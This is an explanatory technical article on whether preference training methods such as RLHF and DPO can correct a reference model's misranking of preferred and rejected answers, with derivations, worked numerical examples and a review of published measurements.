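# Can preference training correct a reference model's ranking errors?

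## Preference training and the role of the reference model

Preference training is the stage in building a chatbot at which developers adjust a language model using people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. A model trained on ordinary text continues a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and raise the probability of each token in those answers. This produces a usable assistant, but the examples do not show which of two plausible answers is worse.

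Preference training learns from comparisons between answers. In the standard procedure, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to the same prompt and a human rater marks the better one. This gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Two families of methods learn from such pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a model of the raters' preferences, then trains the language model to score well under it. Direct methods, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the intermediate model. Both usually start from the fine-tuned model and keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model π_ref, to measure how far the trained model, called the policy π_θ, has moved.

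The reference model often misranks the pairs used for training. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) computed the probabilities that three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model assign to the answer pairs in UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset. Even a version that had already gone through preference training gave the rejected answer the higher probability in about 45% of pairs.

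### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison yields one bit, while training needs a graded signal. The bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

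A reward gap of zero means that raters split evenly. With a gap of 1.10, 75% of raters prefer the higher-reward response, and with a gap of 2, 88% do. Conversely, if a share α of raters prefers y_w, the reward gap Δr equals log(α/(1 − α)). Logarithms are natural throughout.

The model simplifies human preferences. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that these preferences are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that raters disagree in ways a single score cannot represent. Most of the theory below still assumes that the model holds.

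In RLHF, the scores come from a reward model. It is typically the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it to minimize −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset. This loss shrinks as the score of the preferred answer, y_w, rises relative to that of the rejected answer, y_l.

### The RLHF objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process goes astray, because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it was trained on. A policy that wanders far enough will find text that scores well by mistake, or will collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore maximizes reward minus a penalty:

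maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The average E is over prompts and the answers the policy generates. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over those answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their probabilities diverge. This penalty is called the KL anchor, and a larger β strengthens it, keeping the policy closer to the reference.

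The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few steps. Fix a prompt, write out the KL term and divide the objective by −β. Maximizing the objective now amounts to minimizing the average of

log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β))].

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), makes it one. Call that distribution π*. The quantity to minimize is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, the best policy is

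π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The reward therefore acts as a multiplier on the reference model's probability. An answer to which the reference model assigns a very low probability stays unlikely unless its reward is high enough to compensate.

For a preference pair this becomes a simple sum. Define the log-probability margin of a model π on a pair as δ(π) = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which is positive when the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Its unit is the nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Take the logarithm of the solution for each of the two answers and subtract. Z(x) is the same for both and drops out, leaving the identity as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write it:

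δ(π*) = δ(π_ref) + Δr/β.

The ideal policy's margin is the reference model's margin, δ(π_ref), plus a correction proportional to how strongly raters prefer one response over the other. If δ(π_ref) is below zero, the reference model misranks the pair, and this identity does not guarantee a correction large enough to make the ideal policy's margin positive.

### DPO

DPO reads the same identity in the other direction. Rearranged, it gives Δr = β(δ(π*) − δ(π_ref)), so the reward gap is available from two language models without any reward model. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater prefers y_w as σ(β(δ(π*) − δ(π_ref))). DPO replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training and maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices, which means minimizing, for each pair,

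−log σ(β(δ(π_θ) − δ(π_ref))).

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares DPO to supervised learning because the policy learns directly from the preference data. The loss has no KL penalty. It constrains the policy to stay near the reference model implicitly, by subtracting δ(π_ref), and Raheja and Pochhi caution that this constraint is guaranteed to hold only at the optimum, not at intermediate stages of training.

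The loss rewards improvement on the reference. It weights each pair's gradient by σ(−β(δ(π_θ) − δ(π_ref))), which falls as the policy's margin rises above the reference's. Training normally begins with the policy equal to the reference, so every pair starts with weight 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains. A pair that the reference ranks badly wrong therefore starts with the same weight as one it ranks correctly.

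### Ranking accuracy, reward accuracy and win rate

The same model can do well on one measure of preference training and badly on another. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs on which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability, so that δ(π_θ) is at least zero. Reward accuracy is the share on which the policy's margin exceeds the reference's, even if the policy's margin is negative. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a human or language model judge prefers the policy's newly generated answer to a baseline model's, so it is not computed on the pairs.

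Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B, and C. Raters compared only A and B, and preferred A. A judge also compares each of the three answers with a baseline model's answer.

| Answer | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Against the baseline's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 1% | 5% | wins |
| B (rejected) | 60% | 30% | loses |
| C (not in the pair) | 39% | 65% | wins |

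The margin between A and B has risen from log(1/60) ≈ −4.1 to log(5/30) ≈ −1.8, so reward accuracy on this pair is 100%. Ranking accuracy is 0% because B is still six times as likely as A. The win rate has risen from the reference's 40% to 70%, but most of that 70% comes from C, which no rater compared. If the judge had disliked C, the win rate would have been 5%, with reward accuracy and ranking accuracy unchanged.

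The gap between the first two metrics also appears in real models. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained a model with DPO on UltraFeedback. In almost half of the training pairs where the chosen answer had the higher reward, the policy still gave the rejected answer the higher probability, measured as an average per token. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice because users receive answers sampled from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference. They do not propose it as a measure of quality, and a model could rank every pair correctly and still write badly.

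### Why length matters

Real answers have far smaller probabilities than those in the table. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum of terms that are never positive, and each additional token normally lowers it. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the small model GPT-2 Medium starts DPO training on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, with an average log-probability of −247 for preferred answers and −259 for rejected ones. A log-probability of −247 is a probability of roughly 1 in 10^107. A margin of 20 nats is modest compared with totals of that size, since ten extra tokens at two nats each produce it.

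A misranked pair may therefore reflect length more than a judgment of quality, especially since raters tend to prefer longer answers. Chen and colleagues print an HH-RLHF conversation that ends with the user deciding to check a VPN provider's reviews. The preferred reply is a long paragraph of advice on choosing a service, and the rejected reply is only "You're welcome." Their reference model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, gives the pair a margin of −457.6 nats. With β = 0.1, reversing that ranking would require a reward gap above 45.8 even in theory, which corresponds to fewer than one dissenting rater in 10^19.

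Length normalization replaces the sum of an answer's token log-probabilities with their average. For example, if a preferred answer of 120 tokens has a log-probability of −228 and a rejected answer of 104 tokens has one of −208, the margin on the sums is −20 and the pair counts as misranked. The averages are −1.9 and −2.0, which rank the pair correctly. Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on the test pairs of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit replies, and found 23.8% using sums and 44.9% using averages.

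Researchers disagree about whether to compare answers by the sum of their token log-probabilities or by the average. Meng and colleagues argue for the average because it approximates the quantity that guides generation, and some search procedures do use it to choose among candidate texts. Chen and colleagues report both but doubt that the average means much in practice, since it is unclear how one would sample from it. Ordinary sampling draws one token at a time, so the probability of producing a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The sum is the logarithm of that product, so it is the correct quantity for describing what a sampling model does. However, it is a poor measure of whether the model can distinguish a good answer from a bad one when the two differ much in length.

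The case for length normalization is stronger when the training loss has no reference model. If the preferred answer is longer, a loss on summed log-probabilities must inflate the probability of long text to rank that answer first. When Meng and colleagues removed the normalization from SimPO, their reference-free method, the model produced long, repetitive output. One 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. DPO has some protection without normalization because the policy's and the reference's log-probabilities both fall with length, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the effect. But this cancellation applies only to the reward, and the policy's own margin between the two answers still includes any length disadvantage inherited from the reference.

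### A worked pair

One example will recur in the sections that follow. Let β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. Let the reference margin be −20 nats, so that the reference considers the rejected answer about 485 million times as likely as the preferred one. And let 75% of raters choose the preferred answer. The reward gap is then Δr = log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 ≈ 1.10, the correction is Δr/β ≈ 11, and the optimum is

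δ(π*) ≈ −20 + 11 = −9.

Training that reaches this optimum multiplies the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one by about 59,000, but the rejected answer is still about 8,200 times as likely as the preferred one. The pair counts as a success under reward accuracy, since −9 exceeds −20, but as a failure under ranking accuracy. Yang and colleagues stress that such a result is the best available trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model, not a malfunction of RLHF.

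Whether the optimum ranks the pair correctly depends on β and the level of rater agreement. At the same β, the ranking would be correct only if more than 88% of raters agreed. With 75% agreement, β would have to be below about 0.055 for the ranking to be correct. At that level of agreement, the optimum margin is about +90 at β = 0.01 and about −18 at β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization.

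The figure of −9 also assumes that training uses the true split among raters. Many datasets record only one verdict per pair. Treating that verdict as unanimous makes the optimal margin infinite, and Chen and colleagues warn against doing so.

Whether preference training can correct a pair like this thus depends partly on the objective and partly on what training achieves in practice. Chen and colleagues found that real training runs rarely reverse rankings. Researchers have proposed several remedies. Some drop the reference, so that training acts on the policy's own margin. Others leave the loss alone and change the training pairs, choosing or generating answers that the model can realistically learn to rank. Still others replace the reference, either with a stronger model at the outset or with the current policy as training proceeds.

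## The case that ranking errors survive training

The worked pair showed that a misranking can survive even perfect training. Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how often misrankings survive real training. They scored released models on public preference datasets, calculated how well those models could have done in the ideal case, and followed individual pairs through DPO. They found that training seldom reverses a ranking, and much of the work on remedies starts from that result.

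### Released models

Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each of six datasets and computed the probabilities that openly available models assign to the answers. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to 7-billion-parameter models such as Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, and only some had been through preference training. On most datasets, the preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60% of examples correctly, where guessing would get 50%. This was true whether answers were compared by summed or averaged log-probabilities.

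The exception was Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, a dataset of machine-generated answers, on which three of the four preference-trained models ranked about 95% of pairs correctly by averages. Low scores on the other datasets may therefore be partly due to how close or contestable the human comparisons are. The UltraFeedback scores are not comparable with the pairwise ones, because each prompt has four answers and Chen and colleagues gave credit only when a model put all four in the right order. Chance is then 1 in 24, or about 4%, and every model scored between 1% and 4%.

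Several of the models exist in versions from before and after preference training, which allows a rough comparison on the test pairs of HH-RLHF:

| Model | Ranking accuracy by averages | Ranking accuracy by sums |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, fine-tuned → after DPO | 49.5% → 50.9% | 46.2% → 46.5% |
| Tulu 2 7B, fine-tuned → after DPO | 51.8% → 51.4% | 46.7% → 46.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, base → Chat | 52.1% → 52.0% | 46.3% → 46.2% |
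| Gemma 7B, base → instruction-tuned | 51.9% → 52.5% | 46.5% → 46.7% |

No figure changes by more than 1.4 percentage points, which could be chance with 1,000 examples. But developers trained these models on various datasets, some undisclosed, so the table mostly shows that preference training on other data does little to improve how models rank HH-RLHF's pairs. It doesn't show whether a model learns to correctly rank the pairs it trains on.

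Supervised fine-tuning does not help much either. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred answers alone, ranking accuracy barely rose. This did not surprise them, since a model trained only on preferred answers learns nothing about how they compare with the rejected ones. The usual way of making a reference model therefore leaves the misrankings in place.

### How far models fall short of the ideal

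A score of 54% would be less troubling if the objective itself allowed little more. To find the limit, Chen and colleagues defined the idealized ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a policy would rank correctly if it optimized the RLHF or DPO objective perfectly, with the true split among raters as its data. The identity from the previous section supplies the calculation. If a share α of raters chose the preferred answer, the ideal policy ranks the pair correctly when

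δ(π_ref) + (1/β)·log(α/(1 − α)) > 0.

This requires the raters' votes on each pair, which most datasets do not include. The validation split of Alpaca Farm has several human votes per pair. Where three of four raters agreed, the reward gap is log 3 ≈ 1.10, as in the worked pair. Where all four agreed, the gap would be infinite, so Chen and colleagues set the dissenting share to 0.001, which gives a gap of about 6.9. They did not know every model's β, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10.

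The table lists each model's measured accuracy with the lowest and median idealized accuracy over those five values. The highest idealized accuracy is 100% in every case except Gemma by averages, where it is 97%.

| Model | Compared by | Measured | Lowest ideal | Median ideal | Shortfall from median (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B IT | averages | 54% | 73% | 73% | 19 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | averages | 53% | 87% | 97% | 44 |
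| Tulu 2 7B DPO | averages | 53% | 87% | 97% | 44 |
| Zephyr 7B DPO | averages | 54% | 86% | 98% | 44 |
| Gemma 7B IT | sums | 40% | 67% | 93% | 53 |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | sums | 42% | 91% | 99% | 57 |
| Zephyr 7B DPO | sums | 42% | 90% | 99% | 57 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | sums | 40% | 91% | 99% | 59 |

Chen and colleagues call this shortfall, which ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points, the alignment gap. The ideal is sometimes well below 100%, because a strong KL anchor preserves some of the reference model's errors, but the models fall far short of even that.

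The figures for sums are hard to reconcile with the formula, though. At β = 10, a unanimous vote moves the margin by only 0.7 nats. The reference versions of Zephyr, Tulu and Llama 2 rank about 42% of these pairs correctly by sums. To raise that to 90%, almost half of all pairs would need a reference margin between −0.7 and 0, but margins on whole answers are usually far wider. The true ceiling for sums is probably lower than the table shows, and the largest gaps smaller. Averages differ much less between answers, so their ceilings are more plausible.

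Part of the gap may also come from the ordinary difficulty of generalizing preferences to new examples, rather than from a failure of training. The formula assumes the policy was optimized on the same pairs used to score it, but nothing indicates that these four models were trained on Alpaca Farm's validation pairs.

### Following pairs through training

Chen and colleagues removed that doubt by training models themselves and scoring them on their own training pairs. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with three random seeds each, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on HH-RLHF. They chose the learning rate, batch size and β by a search on one seed and kept those settings for the other two. The search covered β from 0.01 to 10 for GPT-2 and Pythia, but they fixed β at 0.1 for Llama 2. They trained the two smaller models for five passes through the data, but Llama 2 for only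 one because they had limited computing power.

They then took 1,000 random training pairs and sorted them repeatedly during training by whether the reference ranked each pair correctly and whether the current policy did. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, this separates pairs that DPO corrected from pairs that were ranked correctly all along. It also shows which pairs the reference ranked correctly but the policy got wrong.

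In the most fully described run, which used Pythia 2.8B, the loss fell steadily, but when held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the misranked pairs. The off-the-shelf Pythia model misranks about 53% of HH-RLHF's training pairs. If the fine-tuned reference misranked a similar share, DPO corrected fewer than about 53 of the 1,000 pairs. It also caused some correctly ranked pairs to become misranked. DPO mostly widened the gap between policy and reference on pairs that the reference already ranked correctly.

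Developers commonly keep the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, which most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached at the end of the first pass through the training data. When training continued, held-out loss began to rise, which usually indicates overfitting, and ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that. The models could therefore reverse many more of these rankings, but only by becoming worse at predicting preferences on new pairs.

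This experiment is the best evidence that ranking errors survive training, but it is narrow. Chen and colleagues report that their main results held for all three models and all seeds. However, they used only one dataset, HH-RLHF, and all three models date from 2023 or earlier. They expect the finding to extend to other datasets because their theory does not depend on HH-RLHF, and they recommend testing this.

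HH-RLHF also has only one preference label per pair. Some of these labels are surely mistaken or idiosyncratic, yet the experiment counts a model that doesn't adopt them as failing to learn. In one pair that Chen and colleagues print, a user wants to put heavy things inside a piano to throw it out of tune. The preferred reply suggests calling it a "dumpster fire piano", while the rejected reply offers suggestions and warns about damage. A model that still ranks the rejected reply higher after training is not obviously wrong.

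### The loss that a correct ranking requires

Why would the loss keep falling while the rankings stay put? Chen and colleagues answer with a short theorem. Let c be the size of the reference's error on a pair, meaning the log-probability of the rejected answer minus that of the preferred one, so that c = −δ(π_ref). On a misranked pair c is positive. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most

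−log σ(βc).

The proof takes a few lines. Put −c in place of δ(π_ref) in the DPO loss, which becomes

−log σ(β(δ(π_θ) + c)).

Because σ is increasing and −log is decreasing, this loss strictly decreases as the policy's margin δ(π_θ) increases. The loss equals −log σ(βc) when the margin is zero, so it is at or below that value exactly when the margin is zero or more. A policy ranks the pair correctly, by definition, when its margin is zero or more, so the theorem holds in both directions.

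Every pair starts training with the same loss, log 2 ≈ 0.69, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. The loss must then fall by an amount that depends on c before the policy ranks the pair correctly. The table gives the loss threshold for β = 0.1 and the level of rater agreement at which the perfect optimum would rank the pair correctly.

| Reference's error c (nats) | DPO loss needed for a correct ranking | Rater agreement needed at the optimum |
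|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

The last column comes from the ideal policy's margin, which is −c + (1/β)·log(α/(1 − α)). The margin is at least zero when log(α/(1 − α)) is at least βc. Applying σ to both sides, which turns log-odds back into a share, gives α ≥ σ(βc).

The two columns express the same condition. DPO implicitly predicts what share of raters will choose the preferred answer, and its loss on a pair is minus the logarithm of that share. A loss of 0.13 therefore corresponds to a prediction that 88% of raters agree. In the worked pair, where c = 20 and 75% of raters agree, a policy that predicts the raters exactly has a loss of −log 0.75 ≈ 0.29 on the preferred verdict. To rank the pair correctly, the policy would have to reduce that loss to 0.13, which means predicting 88% agreement when the true figure is 75%.

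The threshold explains why average loss is a poor guide to rankings. At this β, a loss of 0.3 is enough for a correct ranking when the reference starts out 10 nats wrong, but not when it starts out 20 nats wrong. If the reference already ranks the pair correctly, Chen and colleagues prove that any loss of 0.6 or less is enough. They also plotted loss against c for 1,000 training pairs at each model's best checkpoint. The pairs that the policy ranked correctly were mostly those that the reference had already ranked correctly.

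Chen and colleagues conclude from the theorem that even mild errors in the reference can make it "virtually impossible" for DPO to correct a ranking. This goes further than the proof, which gives a loss threshold but doesn't show whether training can reach it. A low threshold also isn't a direct measure of difficulty. With β = 0.01, correcting a 20-nat error requires a loss of only 0.60, which looks much easier than the 0.13 required with β = 0.1, but the policy's margin still has to rise by the same 20 nats. The evidence that training does not raise it that far comes from the reversal experiment.

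For one relative of DPO the algebra does settle the matter. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one,

(δ(π_θ) − δ(π_ref) − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is a constant that plays much the same role as β. DPO's loss on a recorded verdict can always fall a little further, but IPO's reaches zero at a definite target, a fixed distance 1/(2τ) above the reference's margin. Chen and colleagues point out that if the reference's error exceeds this distance, a loss of exactly zero guarantees a wrong ranking. With τ = 0.1 the distance is 5 nats, so IPO would aim to take the worked pair from −20 to −15 and no further. They suggest a larger distance, or one that varies with the reference's error on each pair.

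### Premature satisfaction

Yuan and colleagues proposed a reason why DPO itself might stop short of the threshold. DPO gives a pair's gradient less weight as the policy's margin rises above the reference's, but on a misranked pair the policy's margin can be far above the reference's while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. They call the resulting loss of training signal premature satisfaction.

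In their example, β = 1 and the reference's margin is −3. Once training has raised the policy's margin to −1, it exceeds the reference's by 2, so the pair's weight is σ(−2) ≈ 0.119, down from 0.5 at the start. The policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability, but the pair now has less than a quarter of its original weight.

At β = 0.1, the worked pair's weight falls in the same way but over a wider range of margins. It is 0.5 at a margin of −20, 0.25 at the ideal margin of −9, and 0.12 when the two answers tie at zero. In general, the weight at the tie is one minus the rater agreement in the table above, so for an error of 50 nats it is only 0.007. The weight does not depend on which answer is ahead. Suppose the reference ranks another pair correctly with a margin of +20. As the policy's margin on that pair rises from 20 to 40, its weight also falls from 0.5 to 0.12.

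Yang and colleagues derived a similar result that does not depend on any training run. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies whose margin on a pair is above the reference's but still below zero. They prove that this region exists whenever the reference's error exceeds Δr/β, and that DPO's gradient weight shrinks as a policy moves through it. They also show that as β grows very large, the loss divided by β approaches max(0, δ(π_ref) − δ(π_θ)), which is zero once the policy's margin matches the reference's. On the worked pair, this limit would be zero at a margin of −20, where the pair is still misranked.

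Describing policies as "trapped" in the region is too strong, however, because the weight is small but never zero at any finite β. If a dataset records only one verdict for a pair, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin rises, so the gradient never stops pushing the ranking in the right direction. Premature satisfaction makes corrections slow, and whether it prevents them depends on how long training lasts and how training on other pairs changes the model.

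At the start of ordinary DPO, the policy's margin on each pair equals the reference's, so the two cancel and every pair has the same weight. In a related argument, Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, treat the reference's margin as a fixed offset and claim that a large error leaves the pair with little gradient. They get the timing wrong, because their calculation puts the policy's margin near zero, which is where a correction would finish.

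Premature satisfaction also fails to explain the most extreme cases that Chen and colleagues print. Three HH-RLHF pairs on which the Pythia reference was wrong by more than 400 nats had average losses of 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95 at the best checkpoints. All three are above the starting value of 0.69, so on average across the seeds the policy ended up further from the correct ranking than the reference, and the pairs' gradient weights would have grown during training. In one of these pairs, a parent asks about bath toys. The preferred answer lists about twenty suggestions and breaks off in the middle of an item, while the rejected one is a short paragraph recommending a "bath horse". DPO's loss favors raising the probability of the first relative to the second, but training on average lowered it. The average loss also rose on the piano pair, to 0.86, although the reference was wrong by only 0.26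 nats.

These few pairs were chosen for display, so they can't establish how common such reversals of direction are. But they show that rankings can stay wrong for reasons other than a fading gradient.

### Newer measurements

Later papers have mostly built on the reversal experiment without repeating it. The closest to a replication on a newer model is by Yuan and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on UltraFeedback. They started from a fine-tuned version of the base model, set β to 0.01 and made one pass through the data. After training, the policy ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly by sums. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers, weighted for the best win rate, raised this only to 56.3%.

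The 55.9% figure agrees with the accuracies below 60% that Chen and colleagues found in older models, on a different dataset and with pairs instead of four-way orderings. It does not reproduce their central count of how many training pairs switched order, because it is measured on held-out pairs and combines those the reference model ranked correctly with those it ranked wrongly.

The choice of β also complicates the premature satisfaction explanation. At β = 0.01, a pair that the reference model misranks by 20 nats still has a gradient weight of 0.45 when the policy reaches a tie. The policy would have to gain 200 nats over the reference before the weight fell to 0.119. Fading gradients can therefore have done little to preserve the milder misrankings in this run, and something else must account for many of those that remained.

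Starting from a better model does not seem to remove the problem either. In Yuan and colleagues' count, a Llama 3 model already preference-trained with SimPO still misranked 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, though this was fewer than the raw and merely fine-tuned versions misranked. But SimPO trains on average log-probabilities, while the count uses summed ones, so the model may rank some of those pairs correctly by the measure it trained on.

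Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, accept that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs and test whether training should still focus on them. They multiplied DPO's loss by a factor that gave either more or less weight to the pairs the model ranked wrongly. Increasing the weight gave worse results than plain DPO, but reducing it slightly gave better results, raising the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% to 54.7%.

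If training were simply neglecting the misranked pairs, more emphasis on them should have helped, but Liu and colleagues define "wrong" differently. They judge a pair by DPO's implicit reward, so they emphasize the pairs whose margin is lower under the policy than under the reference. There are none at the start of training, when the policy and the reference agree everywhere. A pair whose margin has risen from −20 to −9 counts as correct, even though the policy still ranks it wrongly. They measured win rates and reward accuracy, but not how many rankings training reversed.

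The same distinction limits theoretical guarantees. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses DPO as a method for predicting which answer raters will choose. The prediction depends on the ratio of policy to reference probabilities, not on the policy's probabilities alone. A guarantee that DPO predicts preferences accurately therefore concerns reward accuracy, and a policy could satisfy it while giving the rejected answer the higher probability on many pairs.

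RLHF is the least understood case. Chen and colleagues say that both RLHF and DPO struggle to teach correct rankings, and the formula for the ideal policy applies to both. But their direct evidence on RLHF consists of scores for finished models such as Llama 2 Chat, whose training pairs are not public. They did not track any pairs through reinforcement learning. Theorem 4.1 and premature satisfaction do not carry over to RLHF, because both describe DPO's loss on recorded pairs, while RLHF updates the policy on answers the policy generates. Reinforcement learning might reverse more or fewer of the reference's rankings than DPO does.

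## Whether the fault lies in the objective, the training or the model

A pair can stay misranked for three reasons. The objective's optimum may itself rank the pair wrongly. Training may stop before reaching a point where the ranking would be right. Or the model may be unable to represent the rewards that the raters' choices imply, however long it trains. These problems need different remedies, and the evidence for them differs greatly in quality.

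### How much the target explains

The ideal policy keeps a misranking whenever the reference's error exceeds the correction, Δr/β. Yang and colleagues found that with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1, the ideal policy would misrank 45.5% of pairs in a version of UltraFeedback. The reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the average correction was only 0.20 nats.

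A correction that small is suspicious because it implies an average reward gap of only 0.02. With that gap, under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would choose the preferred answer just 50.5% of the time. More likely, the reward scores run on a narrower scale than the formula assumes, in which case the 45.5% is little more than the share of pairs that the reference itself misranks. Tests in the same paper support this explanation. Yang and colleagues deliberately worsened reference models by fine-tuning them on rejected answers, and the two shares never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points.

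We can roughly estimate how much misranking the target can explain by assuming that the margins follow a normal distribution with the reported spread and that 75% of raters agree on every pair. At β = 0.1, the correction is 11 nats, and over a third of all pairs would stay misranked at the optimum. At β = 0.01, the correction is 110 nats, and fewer than 1% would stay misranked. The result also depends on how much raters agree. If they split 55 to 45, roughly 30% of pairs would stay misranked even at β = 0.01.

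So the target is a good explanation for the misrankings at β = 0.1, the setting of Chen and colleagues' Llama 2 runs. It is a weaker explanation for Yuan and colleagues' Llama 3 run at β = 0.01, which left 44% of held-out pairs misranked. Unless raters would have been nearly evenly split on most of those pairs, the objective allowed much better rankings than the model reached.

### Training on a single verdict

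DPO usually trains on a hard label, a single recorded verdict treated as certain. A soft label records the share α of raters who chose the preferred answer. Let z = β(δ(π_θ) − δ(π_ref)), which is the reward gap that the policy implies. The hard-label loss is the usual DPO loss, −log σ(z). With a soft label the loss becomes

−α·log σ(z) − (1 − α)·log σ(−z).

The hard-label loss has no minimum at any finite margin, so unlimited training on the worked pair would eventually reverse its ranking. The soft-label loss has slope σ(z) − α, which is zero when the policy predicts the raters' split exactly. By Theorem 3.1 of Chen and colleagues, DPO and RLHF then have the same optimal margin on a pair, given the true shares and a flexible enough model. The proof does not require that margin to be positive.

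The worked pair has β = 0.1, a reference margin of −20 and 75% agreement. The two losses change as follows when its margin rises:

| Policy's margin (nats) | Hard-label loss | Soft-label loss |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (start of training) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −9 (RLHF optimum) | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 0 (tie) | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| +4.4 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| +20 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

Both losses fall as the margin rises to −9. Beyond that point, the hard-label loss keeps falling as the margin moves toward a correct ranking, while the soft-label loss rises because the policy has become too confident about what raters will choose. Once the margin passes about +4.4, the policy predicts the raters' choices worse than the untrained reference does, even though the reference's implied prediction is only 50/50.

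This helps explain why overfitting began before most reversals in Chen and colleagues' training runs. Held-out loss measures how well the model predicts raters' verdicts on new pairs. Raters sometimes disagree with the majority, so overconfidence that carries over to new pairs raises the loss. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss therefore selects for calibrated predictions, and on a pair like this one, a calibrated prediction goes with a wrong ranking. This means that an error that seems to remain because training stopped too early is partly due to the objective.

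The objective can't be the only cause of the ranking errors. Chen and colleagues judge that training ends far from the theoretical optimum, though they could not measure the distance on the pairs they trained on because HH-RLHF has no vote shares from which to calculate that optimum. But the three extreme pairs described earlier ended up further from the correct ranking than they began, which would not be optimal at any level of agreement above 50%.

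Better labels would not fix the ranking either. Suppose a dataset included four verdicts on the worked pair, three for one answer and one for the other. The average of the four hard-label losses would equal the soft-label loss, so the target would no longer be infinite and training would no longer push the policy past −9. Soft labels protect against overconfidence by removing the pressure that would eventually have reversed the pair's ranking.

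### Whether DPO and RLHF part ways on misranked pairs

Yang and colleagues go further, stating in Theorem 3.5 that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum ranks every pair in the dataset correctly, which means δ(π_ref) > −Δr/β for every pair. The worked pair violates this condition because −20 is below −11. They argue that on such pairs DPO no longer optimizes RLHF's objective, only improvement relative to the reference model.

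This conflicts with Theorem 3.1, under which both methods share an optimum at −9. The conflict comes from a step in Yang and colleagues' proof that the methods diverge. They start from the RLHF optimum, multiply the preferred answer's probability by e^ε, divide the rejected answer's by the same factor, and rescale so the probabilities sum to one. The margin rises by 2ε and the DPO loss on the recorded verdict falls, so the RLHF optimum cannot be DPO's minimum.

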